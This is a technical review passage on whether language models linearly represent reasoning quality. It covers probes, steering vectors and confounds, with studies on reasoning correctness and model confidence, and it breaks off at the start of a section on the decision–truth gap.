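# Are abstract properties of reasoning quality linearly represented inside language models?

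## The question and the terms it needs

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the inside of a trained neural network, not only its output. A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers, and many properties of the text correspond to simple geometric patterns in those numbers. For instance, the numbers for praise differ from those for complaint by a shift in a roughly fixed direction. Researchers say that the model represents such a property linearly. They can measure the property with a one-line formula and can often change it by adjusting the numbers while the model runs.

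The question here is whether the quality of a model's reasoning is also linearly represented. Current models write out their reasoning on hard problems before they answer, and that reasoning can vary in soundness, in confidence, and in how accurately it reflects what produced the answer. If some direction represented faulty reasoning, a monitor could read it while the model worked, and a developer might even steer the model away from it. The evidence for such directions is harder to judge than the evidence for sentiment, partly because a direction can easily pass the usual tests without representing reasoning quality.

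### Where the numbers are

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It consists of a stack of layers, and each layer computes one vector for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, has 40 layers, and each activation has 5,120 numbers.

A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, write this as a running sum. Leaving out a rescaling step, it is

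hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + attentionₖ + MLPₖ

where hₖ is the activation after layer k. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP part (a small network inside the layer) transforms each token's vector separately. The running sum has a name, the residual stream. Every component reads from it and writes to it, so whatever one layer computes is there for later layers to pick up, and this is where researchers do most of their measuring and nudging.

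The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The model takes each token as input when it writes the next, so the text is both an output and part of the computation. A chain of 1,000 tokens in Qwen3-14B produces 40,000 activations, so anyone who claims that the model represents something has to say which activations represent it.

### Reading an activation and changing it

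Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones. She runs a few hundred labelled reviews through the model and keeps the activation h at the last token of each, at one layer. Then she fits a linear probe, which is the simplest kind of classifier:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The product w · h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and σ maps the sum to a probability p between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the offset b so that p is high for positive reviews and low for negative ones, while the model stays unchanged. If the probe also works on reviews not used in fitting, the property is linearly decodable. Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1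 for perfect ranking.

A second route needs no fitting. The mean difference is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Dividing v by its length leaves a unit vector, a direction in the strict sense. Steering puts such a vector to work. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation h with

h + αv

and lets the remaining layers carry on from there. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the opposite way.

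For example, suppose each activation has two numbers, and the activations average (3, 2) for positive reviews and (1, 3) for negative ones. The difference between these averages is v = (2, −1). If the probe also uses v as its weights, setting b = −1.5 puts its boundary halfway between the averages. A lukewarm review at (1.5, 2.5) then scores −1, which the sigmoid converts to p ≈ 0.27. Adding v once moves the activation to (3.5, 1.5), which raises the score to 4 and p to 0.98.

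That jump proves nothing about the model. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) show in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that adding αv always raises the reading along v by α times the squared length of v, here from −1 to 4. The same would happen with a meaningless vector. Only the text the model produces can show whether the later layers turn the altered activation into a warmer review.

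### A hypothesis that is really several

The linear representation hypothesis is that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. In Barez and colleagues' formulation, projecting an activation onto a concept's direction gives the approximate strength of the concept, and adding the direction to the activation influences behaviour accordingly. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, while the weak version covers only some.

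Lee and colleagues list counterexamples to the strong version. For example, several models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single line can capture. The weak version, that some concepts are represented linearly, is nearly impossible to refute, because its defender can always reply that a failed concept is not one of them. Lee and colleagues therefore propose tying every claim to one model, one location in it, one exactly defined feature and one dataset.

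How researchers define a feature can determine how well a linear probe detects it. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a small network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for black against white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" on the same network reached 99%. A probe for "good reasoning" may likewise perform poorly only because the researchers' definition does not match the distinction the model makes.

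Lee and colleagues also distinguish between forming a representation and using it. A representation of a property has formed once the property can be decoded from the activations, and this is all a probe can test. The model uses the representation if its later computation draws on it to produce the output.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the linear representation hypothesis has never been a single hypothesis. They find that researchers have treated a feature as a displacement between activations, a readout computed by a probe, one term in a sum, or a subspace of several dimensions. These are different mathematical objects. A probe takes in an activation and returns a number, while a steering vector is a step from one activation to another. Both are stored as lists of d numbers, and researchers routinely treat them as the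 same thing.

The toy example shows why that is risky. If we multiply the first coordinate of every activation by ten, as if changing metres to decimetres, the mean difference changes from (2, −1) to (20, −1), while the probe's weights must become (0.2, −1) to give the same readings. The two vectors were identical and now point in quite different directions, though only the units have changed. Yao and colleagues conclude that turning a probe into a steering vector requires a choice of geometry, which most studies make without stating it. Their argument is purely mathematical and does not show that any particular study went wrong, but it means we cannot assume that a direction that detects a property well will also steer the model well. Experiments described later in this report find that the best directions for detection and steering often differ.

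A plain sum of concept vectors may also be too limited to describe what models represent. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that adding up vectors for 2, 1 and 7 gives the same total in any order, so the sum cannot distinguish 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. They propose that models bind each item to a role, such as "first" or "subject", and add up the bound pairs. A linear probe works under their account too, so a working probe is not evidence for one theory over the other. The limitation of plain sums matters for reasoning because the quality of an argument depends heavily on which statement supports which.

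With all this in view, a sentence like "the model represents whether its reasoning is correct" comes apart into four claims, each more ambitious than the last:

1. The property is decodable: a linear probe predicts it on held-out examples of the same kind.
2. One direction serves across tasks and positions. A probe fitted on algebra works on logic puzzles without refitting, and in the middle of a chain of thought as well as at its end.
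3. Adding the direction changes behaviour as predicted, and does so more than a random vector of equal length.
4. Adding it changes that property and little else. A "confidence" vector that also shortens every answer would meet the third claim and fail this one.

The claims in the ladder do not strictly imply one another, since a vector might steer one task well and no other. Lee and colleagues' definition does not include claim 2, because it ties each statement to one dataset, but anyone who speaks of *the* correctness direction assumes that claim.

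### What a successful probe may have found instead

Even the first claim is easy to overrate, because activations are so rich that a probe can extract a great deal from them, including things the model never learned. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) studies this problem in vision models and in a simulation. In the simulation, a linear readout recovered the hidden variables almost perfectly from an untrained network with random weights, once the network was about 100 units wide. Predicting the activations from the variables did distinguish this network from a suitably trained one. The variables accounted for about 99% of the variation in the trained network's activations and about 20% in the random network's. This reverse test is too demanding here, since nobody expects reasoning quality to account for most of the variation in a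 language model's activations. But the simulation shows that a high probe score alone is weak evidence that a model has learned a property.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the control task, the classic check on whether a probe's accuracy reflects the activations or the probe's own ability to memorise, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe on those tags, which it could learn only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is the gap between the two accuracies. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its accuracy on the real task was much weaker evidence about the activations. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes.

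Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that this control is unnaturally easy for a probe that memorises. A word like "love" always carries the same tag in the control task, whereas in real English it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. A larger problem is that random labels reveal when a probe has learned the task itself, but not when it reads a real property other than the one the researcher intended.

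A probe trained to detect errors may instead detect a correlated property, such as sentence length. If wrong answers tend to be long, the probe will easily beat its random-label control, because the activations do encode length. To detect this problem, a researcher has to identify the correlated property and hold it fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position in the text this way. Success rates differ between positions, so the control shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position. The probes still beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

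For reasoning, the hardest confound to rule out is the difficulty of the question. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) probed a small model over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic puzzles, before it had stated an answer. The probe predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens. Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions and compared the probe with a baseline that combined token probabilities with simple facts about each question, such as the length of the proof it needs. The baseline reached 0.681 without using the model's internal activations, and the probe reached 0.683. A probe that had learned only to recognize hard questions would have given similar results.

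Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question removes differences in question difficulty. Kirin's probe ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, so it had detected more than difficulty. But a simple word-count classifier reading the same 48 tokens did as well, so the probe had not detected anything beyond what was available in the text.

Length is easier to control for. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting from hidden states whether a model's program will pass its tests, compared with 0.657 from prompt length alone. One version of its pipeline first subtracts the part of each activation that prompt length linearly predicts. A baseline that uses more features of the text can come much closer to a probe's accuracy. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing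 Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on eleven visible features of a chain of thought, including how often the model backtracks, and it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.77–0.78. Their probe, a small neural network rather than a linear probe, reached 0.81.

The third common correlate is telltale words, and testing on fresh data usually reveals when a probe relies on them. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious requests flagged 40–80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process". *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found false alarms on 29–42% of such prompts, and also that a decision threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. But some probes detect more than vocabulary. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes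 for the kind of capability a request calls for fell from 94% to 60% on deliberately misleading wording, which was much lower than the ordinary test had suggested but still above the 39% of a classifier that counts words.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) warn in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* that a probe that seems to detect a type of reasoning may be detecting the format of the task. They gave 750 problems in deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation) to Qwen3-14B, and a linear probe distinguished the three types with 100% accuracy. But each type came from a different benchmark. After they subtracted what the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length predict, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%.

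Reasoning type and benchmark coincided exactly in Sahoo and colleagues' data, so subtracting one was bound to subtract the other, whatever the model represents. Their inference that the whole separation was due to format is therefore a little too strong, but they did show that the perfect score is no evidence that the model represents reasoning type. In their more informative steering test, mean-difference vectors between the types restored accuracy in 40.0% of cases, compared with an average of 31.7% for twenty random vectors of the same length, a gap well within chance (p = 0.286).

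### What makes reasoning quality different

A concrete feature is a property of content or form that a reader can see in the text, such as its language, topic or sentiment. A reasoning-quality property concerns how a model reasons, rather than what it reasons about. Its label depends on how the text relates to something outside it, such as the task or the cause of the model's answer. Annotators can tell that a review is positive by reading it. But they need the equation to tell whether "so x = 4" is right, and they need to know what made the model choose B to tell whether "I chose B because of the second clue" is honest.

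*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusal from correctness. Refusal is the model's own decision, so something inside the model must encode it, whereas correctness is a relation between the output and the world "that the model need not represent". In the paper's experiments, activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt. Honesty about reasons falls between the two, because the real cause of an answer must be somewhere in the computation, but the model need not compute whether its written explanation matches that cause.

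The label can also change partway through a chain of thought. A chain may set up the right approach, make a sign error and then reason carefully from the wrong result. Most studies label the whole chain by its final answer, so the good steps before the error count as failures. A better label takes more computation. Subhnil and colleagues cut each chain at many points, had the model continue from each cut between 4 and 16 times, and counted how often it still reached the right answer. Incorrect chains, which all get the same final-answer label, then split into three groups. In some, the problem was beyond the model from the start. In others, another attempt could have succeeded from every point they checked. In the rest, a particular step ruined a chain that had been recoverable.

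The following sections examine five properties of reasoning quality. Researchers have to use a stand-in label for each one, and each has an obvious correlate that a probe might detect instead of the property itself.

| Property | What the label depends on | Common stand-in | Correlate to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being on the right track | The text and the task | Correctness of the final answer | Difficulty of the question |
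| Confidence | The model's own uncertainty | The confidence it states, or the probability of its answer token | Hedging words, difficulty |
| Honesty of the stated reasoning | The text and the cause of the answer | Whether the text mentions a hint planted in the prompt | Presence of the hint itself |
| Reliance on shortcuts and memory | The method behind the answer | Whether the answer survives a change to the problem | Familiar wording, source of the data |
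| Deliberation | The amount and kind of work done | Length, or the frequency of rechecking | Length without any added thought |

The five reasoning-quality properties are not independent, so a probe for one can detect another. This may be the hardest confound. Kirin's probe for correctness, for example, may have been detecting how early an answer commits to a conclusion. Among pairs of answers to the same question, it ranked the right answer higher 76% of the time when the wrong answer committed first, and only 52% of the time otherwise.

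## Whether the reasoning is on the right track

A chain of thought can be on the right track in two senses. Local viability means that the goal is still reachable from the current step, and eventual correctness means that the whole chain will end in the right answer. Suppose a model has to make 50 from the numbers 2, 3 and 10, using each at most once. If it adds 2 and 3, the step is viable, because it has 5 and 10 left and 5 × 10 = 50. If it multiplies them, the step is not viable, because it has 6 and 10 left and no operation on those gives 50. Either property can hold without the other. A model that multiplied may go back and solve the puzzle, while a model that added may then write 5 × 10 = 60.

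A developer could use a reliable probe for local viability to tell when the model should backtrack. Eventual correctness is a less reliable guide to whether the current step is sound, because a model usually answers easy questions correctly even if it makes a mistake along the way.

### An earlier probe and the objections to it

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a label that lies between the two. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, they trained linear probes on last-layer activations to predict whether an intermediate answer, one the model reaches partway through its chain of thought, is correct. They then used the probes to stop generation early, since a model that already has the right answer gains little from writing more.

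Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues raise several objections in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026). The most basic is that Zhang and colleagues never steered the model. Their result shows that correctness is decodable, which is a weaker claim than the word "know" in their title suggests. Their use of the last layer also makes steering difficult, because the model has by then finished its computation for the current token, and a change there can influence later reasoning only through the choice of the next token. This limitation doesn't affect a probe used only to decide when to stop.

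Other objections concern the accuracy of the probe. Zhang and colleagues allowed at most 10,000 tokens per problem and left unfinished chains out of parts of their analysis. When Nwadike and colleagues repeated the setup on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems for strong school students, 56.7% of the chains from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model exceeded the limit. Chains that long probably come from problems the model is struggling with, so the omission leaves the probe untested where a warning would be most useful. The MATH problem set was also public before developers trained the models in the study, so a probe might respond to a memorised answer instead of sound reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues do not show that this happened, but it is hard to rule out for any model trained on web text.

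### A puzzle with a label for every step

To rule it out, Nwadike and colleagues trained a model from scratch on ChainSearch, a puzzle based on the numbers round of the television show Countdown. The player gets six numbers and a target between 100 and 999. A move replaces two of the numbers with their sum, difference, product or quotient, provided the result is a positive whole number. The player need not use every number. ChainSearch adds a marker, BACK, that restores an earlier state, so a written solution includes its false starts.

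One of the training examples asks for 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. Its solution runs as follows:

1. 6 × 75 = 450, which leaves 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450.
2. BACK to the six original numbers.
3. 10 × 50 = 500, which leaves 3, 6, 10, 75 and 500.
4. 500 − 75 = 425, the target.
5. The final expression is (10 × 50) − 75.

Nwadike and colleagues use this example to explain local viability, which they call reachability. They say the target can still be reached after 10 × 50 but not after 6 × 75. They are right about 10 × 50 but wrong about 6 × 75, which leaves 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450. Those numbers can still make the target, since 3 × 10 = 30, 50 ÷ 10 = 5, 30 − 5 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. They describe their labels as exact, so the error may affect only this example.

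However, it does point to a complication in the training data. A search program wrote the solutions, guided by human players' rules of thumb. It backtracks whenever another branch looks more promising, even if the current one still leads to the target. A model that imitates these solutions has to learn when the program would backtrack, which is related to reachability, but it could predict this fairly well without representing reachability.

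The model has only 3 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and four layers. Nwadike and colleagues first trained it on about 6.9 million random searches, which taught it to make legal moves, and then on about 808,000 solutions. It solved 71% of test puzzles. No target appears in both the training and the test puzzles, because puzzles with the same target often share a solution. For example, 2 + (8 × 25) makes 202 whatever the other three numbers in the puzzle are.

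The researchers gave each probed position in a solution two labels. Reachability records whether the model can still get from the current state to the target without going back, and final-answer correctness records whether the whole attempt ends in a correct expression. They fitted probes for both labels at many positions, such as the operator, the result of a move and the BACK marker, and at 41 places inside the model. They then tested the probes on 16,114 held-out attempts.

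Both labels are linearly decodable. For final-answer correctness, the AUROC is well above chance early in the attempt, dips slightly, and then climbs to about 0.94 by the end. The curve looks much the same for attempts with at most eight uses of BACK, so a few very long searches do not explain the climb.

The 0.94 is less impressive than it sounds. By the end of an attempt the model has written out its moves, so the probe may only be detecting whether they reach the target, which simple arithmetic can check. The early readings are more interesting, but they may reflect the puzzle's difficulty instead of the quality of the reasoning. For instance, a player with the numbers 1, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 100 can make 101 in one step, while the solution for 103 takes five. Nwadike and colleagues do not compare their probes with a baseline that uses only the puzzle's numbers and the visible moves. Reachability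 also correlates with how many numbers are left, since there are more ways to reach the target with five numbers than with two.

### One correctness direction or several

A probe at one position does not show that the model has a single correctness direction, so Nwadike and colleagues compared candidate directions from three sources: the weights of the linear probes, the mean difference, and directly optimised vectors. To optimise a vector, they froze the model and searched for the one that, when added to an activation, made a correct final expression most probable. They measured agreement between directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

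Directions for final-answer correctness are fairly stable across positions, mainly at the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. At these heads, both the probe weights and the mean difference stay similar from one token of a move to the next. The directions are less stable in the residual stream and the MLP outputs. Over the whole attempt, the mean difference is the most consistent of the three kinds of vector.

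Agreement between the two labels is weaker. Even at the attention heads, the mean-difference directions for reachability and final-answer correctness have a cosine similarity of only about 0.5, as expected if the two properties are related but separate. A study that labels every step by the final answer will therefore find a different direction from one that labels each step on its own merits.

How the vectors are constructed matters even more. At a few attention heads, the directly optimised vectors lie partly in the plane spanned by the other two. In the residual stream and the MLP outputs, they are about as far from that plane as random vectors would be. So in most of the model, the vector that best raises the probability of a correct expression is almost unrelated to the vectors that distinguish correct attempts from incorrect ones.

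### Steering in ChainSearch

Nwadike and colleagues then steered with all three kinds of vector. They ran each test puzzle with and without steering and counted the answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. In the main test, on 256 puzzles, no setting corrected more than five answers. The mean difference corrected five and spoiled four, direct optimisation corrected five and spoiled three, and probe weights applied at all 22 available heads corrected three and spoiled seven. Steering also rarely changed whether the next state was reachable, and the changes it made were in both directions.

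The researchers steered different numbers of heads, reversed the sign of the vector, and moved the intervention to other positions and other parts of the model, but none of these changes helped. Heads chosen for how well they separated right from wrong did no better than random heads. Steering at several points in each attempt changed more answers, mostly for the worse. The vectors did alter the length of the attempts and the use of BACK, but with no common pattern of better reasoning.

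This null result doesn't rule out a small benefit from steering. If the sample matches the model's overall accuracy, about 74 of the 256 puzzles were unsolved before steering. A vector that solved ten of those without causing new failures would have had an obvious effect, but a gain of one or two percentage points would have gone unnoticed. The evidence for the chosen steering strength was also weak, because each setting was tested on only 16 puzzles.

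The failure of direct optimisation looks like the strongest part of the result, because that method does not depend on a probe having found the right direction. Nwadike and colleagues point out that earlier work raised accuracy by steering behaviours such as reflection, and they argue that a vector optimised for correctness itself should in theory find the same improvement.

Their procedure made that unlikely, though. They optimised each vector on searches the model had already written, and rewarded it only for making a correct expression more probable afterwards. Because the vector didn't change the searches during training, the optimiser had no way to favour a vector that improved them, for example by making the model go back sooner. Where the original search had failed, the model had not found the correct expression, and one fixed vector can hardly supply the missing solutions to thousands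 of different puzzles. The experiment is good evidence against the vectors it tested, but weaker evidence that no useful vector exists.

This evidence is limited because it comes from a four-layer model trained on only one kind of puzzle. A large model trained on varied problems might represent correctness in a more general form, or its later computation might use the representation more.

### Seven more attempts in a looped model

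The model that Kirin probed for correctness, discussed in the previous section, has 2.6 billion parameters, about 900 times as many as the ChainSearch model. It is a looped model that runs the same 48 layers four times on each token, so Kirin could track how a signal developed by reading the same layer on every loop.

Kirin used probes to rank several finished answers to the same question by quality. At layer 8, the probe's top choice was among the best answers 40% of the time on the first loop, compared with 28% by chance. This rose to 56% on the second loop and 63% on the third. When tested on the first loop, a probe trained on the last loop did nearly as well as one trained on the first. The simplest reading is that all the loops share roughly one direction and that the signal along it is weak at first.

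The signal was less stable across tasks and models. The early-reasoning probe scored 74% on pairs of answers to the same logic question, but 53% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 57% on a closely related model. Both lower scores are compatible with chance, though the samples were small.

Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, and none consistently raised the success rate:

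- the weights of a probe
- the same weights at a calibrated strength
- the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers
- the gradient of a probe's score
- three small trained networks, called adapters, that produce the vector to add

One of the adapters was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Its reward rose during training, but on 12 new tasks with four attempts each, the model succeeded 23 times out of 48 with the adapter, 22 times with a random direction of the same size, and 21 times without steering.

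These tests are even weaker than those on ChainSearch. Most used between 6 and 12 tasks. Kirin added each vector at a tiny strength and only at the last token of the prompt, where its effect lasted about 32 tokens. The directions also came from older probes, not from the one that predicts correctness before the model states an answer. Kirin accepts that the strengths may have been too small and cites a contrary result. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun et al., 2026) reports gains on long problems from steering along the paths that activations take during reasoning.

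The same signal helped decide what to do with finished reasoning. When Kirin let the model decline the 30% of logic questions that looked least reliable, accuracy on the rest was 92.6% with the probe and 88.4% with visible features alone. The probe was less successful at choosing among four finished answers. It picked a correct one in 34 of 39 cases, compared with 23 expected by chance and 35 for a selector that used only features such as length.

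### Vectors that do raise accuracy

Other studies have raised accuracy on reasoning tasks by adding vectors to a model's activations. In *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025) collected activations from tasks that a model had solved and from contrasting negative examples. They took the direction along which the differences between paired activations varied most and added it at the middle layer. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on simple deduction puzzles and on GSM8K. In two smaller models, it slightly improved accuracy at completing a sentence with the right name.

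In one of their examples, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the question is how many bolts it takes in total. Mistral read "half that much" as half a bolt and answered 2.5 without the vector, but with it the model wrote that the white fibre came to 1 bolt and answered 3. A vector derived from the deduction puzzles improved performance on GSM8K about as much as one derived from GSM8K itself. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector captures something common to reasoning tasks.

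There are reasons to doubt that the vector represents correctness. In one version of the method, the negative examples were strings of 75 random characters, so the vector contrasted solved problems with gibberish. On GSM8K, the gain came from subtracting the vector. This does not contradict the account given by Højer and colleagues, because the sign of a direction found this way is arbitrary, but it does mean that the method cannot identify which end of the direction is good reasoning. They also tried many vector strengths directly on the test questions, and the resulting curve is jagged, so its peak is partly luck. Their main experiments include no random vector for comparison.

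The gains in Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, are much better established. They froze a model's weights, added one vector at every layer, and trained only those vectors by reinforcement learning. For each maths problem the model wrote 16 solutions and a program scored the final answers. Each solution then had an advantage,

a = r − b

where r is its score and b is the average score of the solutions to that problem. Training adjusted the vectors to make solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, in percent.

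| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, tokens drawn at random from its probabilities | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Original model, always the most probable token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| With trained vectors, tokens drawn at random | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| After full fine-tuning, tokens drawn at random | 43.8 | 26.4 |

The steering vectors score within a point of full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the model's billions of weights. But part of their gain comes from making the model's output less erratic, which has little to do with reasoning. In Llama, the steered model scores 14.1 points higher than the original, and the original gains 9.8 of those points if it always chooses the most probable token.

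Sinii and colleagues also studied how the vectors work by training one layer's vector at a time. In Qwen, a vector at the last layer alone raised accuracy from 14.3 to 29.4. It mainly made the model begin its solution with "To". Putting "To" at the start of the solution without changing the activations produced about three quarters of the same gain. In Llama the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was smaller. A vector one layer earlier also promoted "To", along with symbols that start a comment in program code, and favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution".

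None of these results separates correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. An incorrect solution can begin with "To" as easily as a correct one, and the word presumably helps because it leads into the style of worked solution that the model handles best. The vectors at different layers also did not share a single direction. By the time an early vector's effect reached a later layer, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there. Simply adding a vector can make a model reason more accurately, but Sinii and colleagues do not test whether activations along these vectors predict correctness.

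### A separate direction for each question

The largest gains come from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, which covers 25 tasks and two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The model runs on each question twice, once reasoning step by step and once with instructions to give only the answer. For each token in the chain of thought, the researchers replace the last activation of the direct prompt with that token's activation. They call the token's activation recovering if the model then answers correctly, and failed otherwise. On average, 17% of activations are recovering in Llama and 28% in Qwen.

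This label is related to local viability and records whether the model can reach the right answer from a given internal state. Linear probes predict it with an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. In both models, a probe trained on one task beats chance on another in 587 of 600 pairings, though in Llama the average AUROC falls to 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between tasks of different types.

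For steering, the researchers build a direction from each question's own chain,

d = c₊ − 0.5 c₋

where c₊ is the average of the recovering activations and c₋ the average of the failed ones. They then rotate the last activation of the direct prompt until it points along d, keeping its length. Average accuracy rises from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. Both figures are above those for ordinary chains of thought, which are 69% and 77%, and the model writes only about 19 tokens per question.

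These numbers call for caution because the researchers use the correct answer to build the direction. If the answer to a true-or-false question is "True", the recovering activations are the ones that make the model say "True", so their average may be little more than a vector for saying "True". On a task of evaluating logical expressions, steering reached 100% in both models with two or three tokens of output, which is what such a vector would produce. The full rotation also keeps only the original activation's length, so it is closer to replacing the activation than adjusting it. The experiments include no control that would distinguish a direction that carries the answer from one that helps the model work it out.

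The arithmetic tasks offer some evidence that the transplanted activation might supply more than the answer, such as a plan or an intermediate result. On these tasks, the steered model writes out short calculations before reaching the answer, averaging 39 tokens on GSM8K in Llama. Even so, the correct answer determined which activations went into the transplanted one.

Averaging these directions over all the questions in a task removes the benefit. Accuracy is 46% in Llama and 50% in Qwen, about the same as with no steering, even on the questions used to compute the average. This would be expected if each direction mainly carries its own answer, since vectors for "True" and "False" would largely cancel. The exceptions are GSM8K and a task of multi-step sums, where the average direction raises Llama's accuracy from 9% to 32% and from 0% to 48%, respectively, plausibly because it makes the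 model write out steps it was instructed to skip.

The researchers also trained a predictor to predict a question's direction from the direct prompt alone, but it produced no gain. So a probe can distinguish recovering activations from failed ones on new questions, and to some degree on new tasks, but no one has found a way to steer the model on new questions without first consulting their answers.

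### What separates the successes from the failures

Fitting a vector to each question clearly makes a difference, but it requires knowing the answer in advance. It cannot explain the results of Højer and colleagues or Sinii and colleagues, who used the same vectors for every question.

The results loosely track model size. The failures occurred in models with 3 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and most of the gains in models with 7 or 8 billion. But the studies also differ in task, method and sample size, and some smaller models improved too. Sinii and colleagues also trained vectors for models with 1.5 billion parameters that raised accuracy even in related models of the same size. Højer and colleagues applied the same method to models with 1.4, 2.8 and 7 billion parameters and saw slight gains in the two smaller ones, though on a task that hardly requires reasoning.

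The training signal looks more important. Vectors that contrast right with wrong reasoning failed in both ChainSearch and the looped model, while vectors trained on the results of complete solutions nearly matched fine-tuning. Training on results can also produce a vector that raises accuracy by any available means, including a better opening word. Training on results is not enough by itself, as Kirin's adapter shows, though that experiment was small and used very weak steering.

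The studies also differ in how much room for improvement the models had, which may best explain the pattern. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve many of the problems it got wrong when sampling tokens at random, so pushing it towards a better style of solution was enough to improve its results. The models told to answer directly also performed far below what they could do with a chain of thought. The ChainSearch model had been trained on hundreds of thousands of solutions in a single format, so there was probably no better style for a vector to bring out. To solve more puzzles, it had to choose better moves, and the best move depends on the numbers available at that step.

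Researchers could easily test this explanation in ChainSearch by using reinforcement learning on complete searches to train a vector, so that it could change when the model backtracks and which moves it tries. If accuracy still did not change, the training signal could not be the whole explanation. If accuracy rose, they could use the exact labels to check whether the new vector is related to reachability or only produces that puzzle's equivalent of starting with "To".

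## Confidence

A study of a language model's confidence may be about any of three things. Token probability is the probability the model gives to its answer as it writes it. Verbal confidence is the rating the model states when asked how likely the answer is to be correct. Commitment is whether the model stands by the answer when it can withdraw it. These can differ for the same answer, so a direction that represents one does not necessarily represent the others.

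### Measuring the three

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) measured all three on the same questions. In the first phase, a model answers a question, usually by choosing among numbered options. A separate prompt then shows it the question and its answer and asks for a rating. In the second phase, the model sees the question and its answer again and chooses whether to pass the answer on to a user or abstain. Nothing in the first phase mentions this choice, so the model cannot adjust its rating to fit the choice.

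For verbal confidence, the model picked one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering ten percentage points. Some models also gave a whole number from 0 to 100.

Token probability takes more work, because the raw values are usually far too high. Kumaran corrects them with a standard method called temperature scaling:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

ℓᵢ is the logarithm of the raw probability of option i, and the sum runs over all the options. T has one value for each model and benchmark, chosen on separate questions to bring the probabilities as close as possible to the model's actual accuracy. For example, T is 5.1 for Google's Gemma 3 27B on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that Kumaran used in a multiple-choice version with four options. If Gemma gives its answer a raw probability of 99% and splits the rest evenly among the other three options, the calibrated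 probability is about 50%.

Whether a model commits to an answer depends on more than how much it knows. In an earlier study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave several models 1,000 SimpleQA questions with an extra option to abstain. Gemma 3 abstained on 27% of the questions and a much larger DeepSeek model on 82%, even though the DeepSeek model was more accurate when both had to answer every question (68% correct against 55%).

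Different measures of confidence agree only partly, even within one model. Kumaran and colleagues found correlations of 0.32 to 0.43 between verbal confidence and calibrated token probability in the four models they analysed.

### The decision–truth gap

If a model abstains because it doubts its answer, a good measure of confidence should predict abstention about as well as it predicts correctness. Kumaran checks this with the decision–truth gap:

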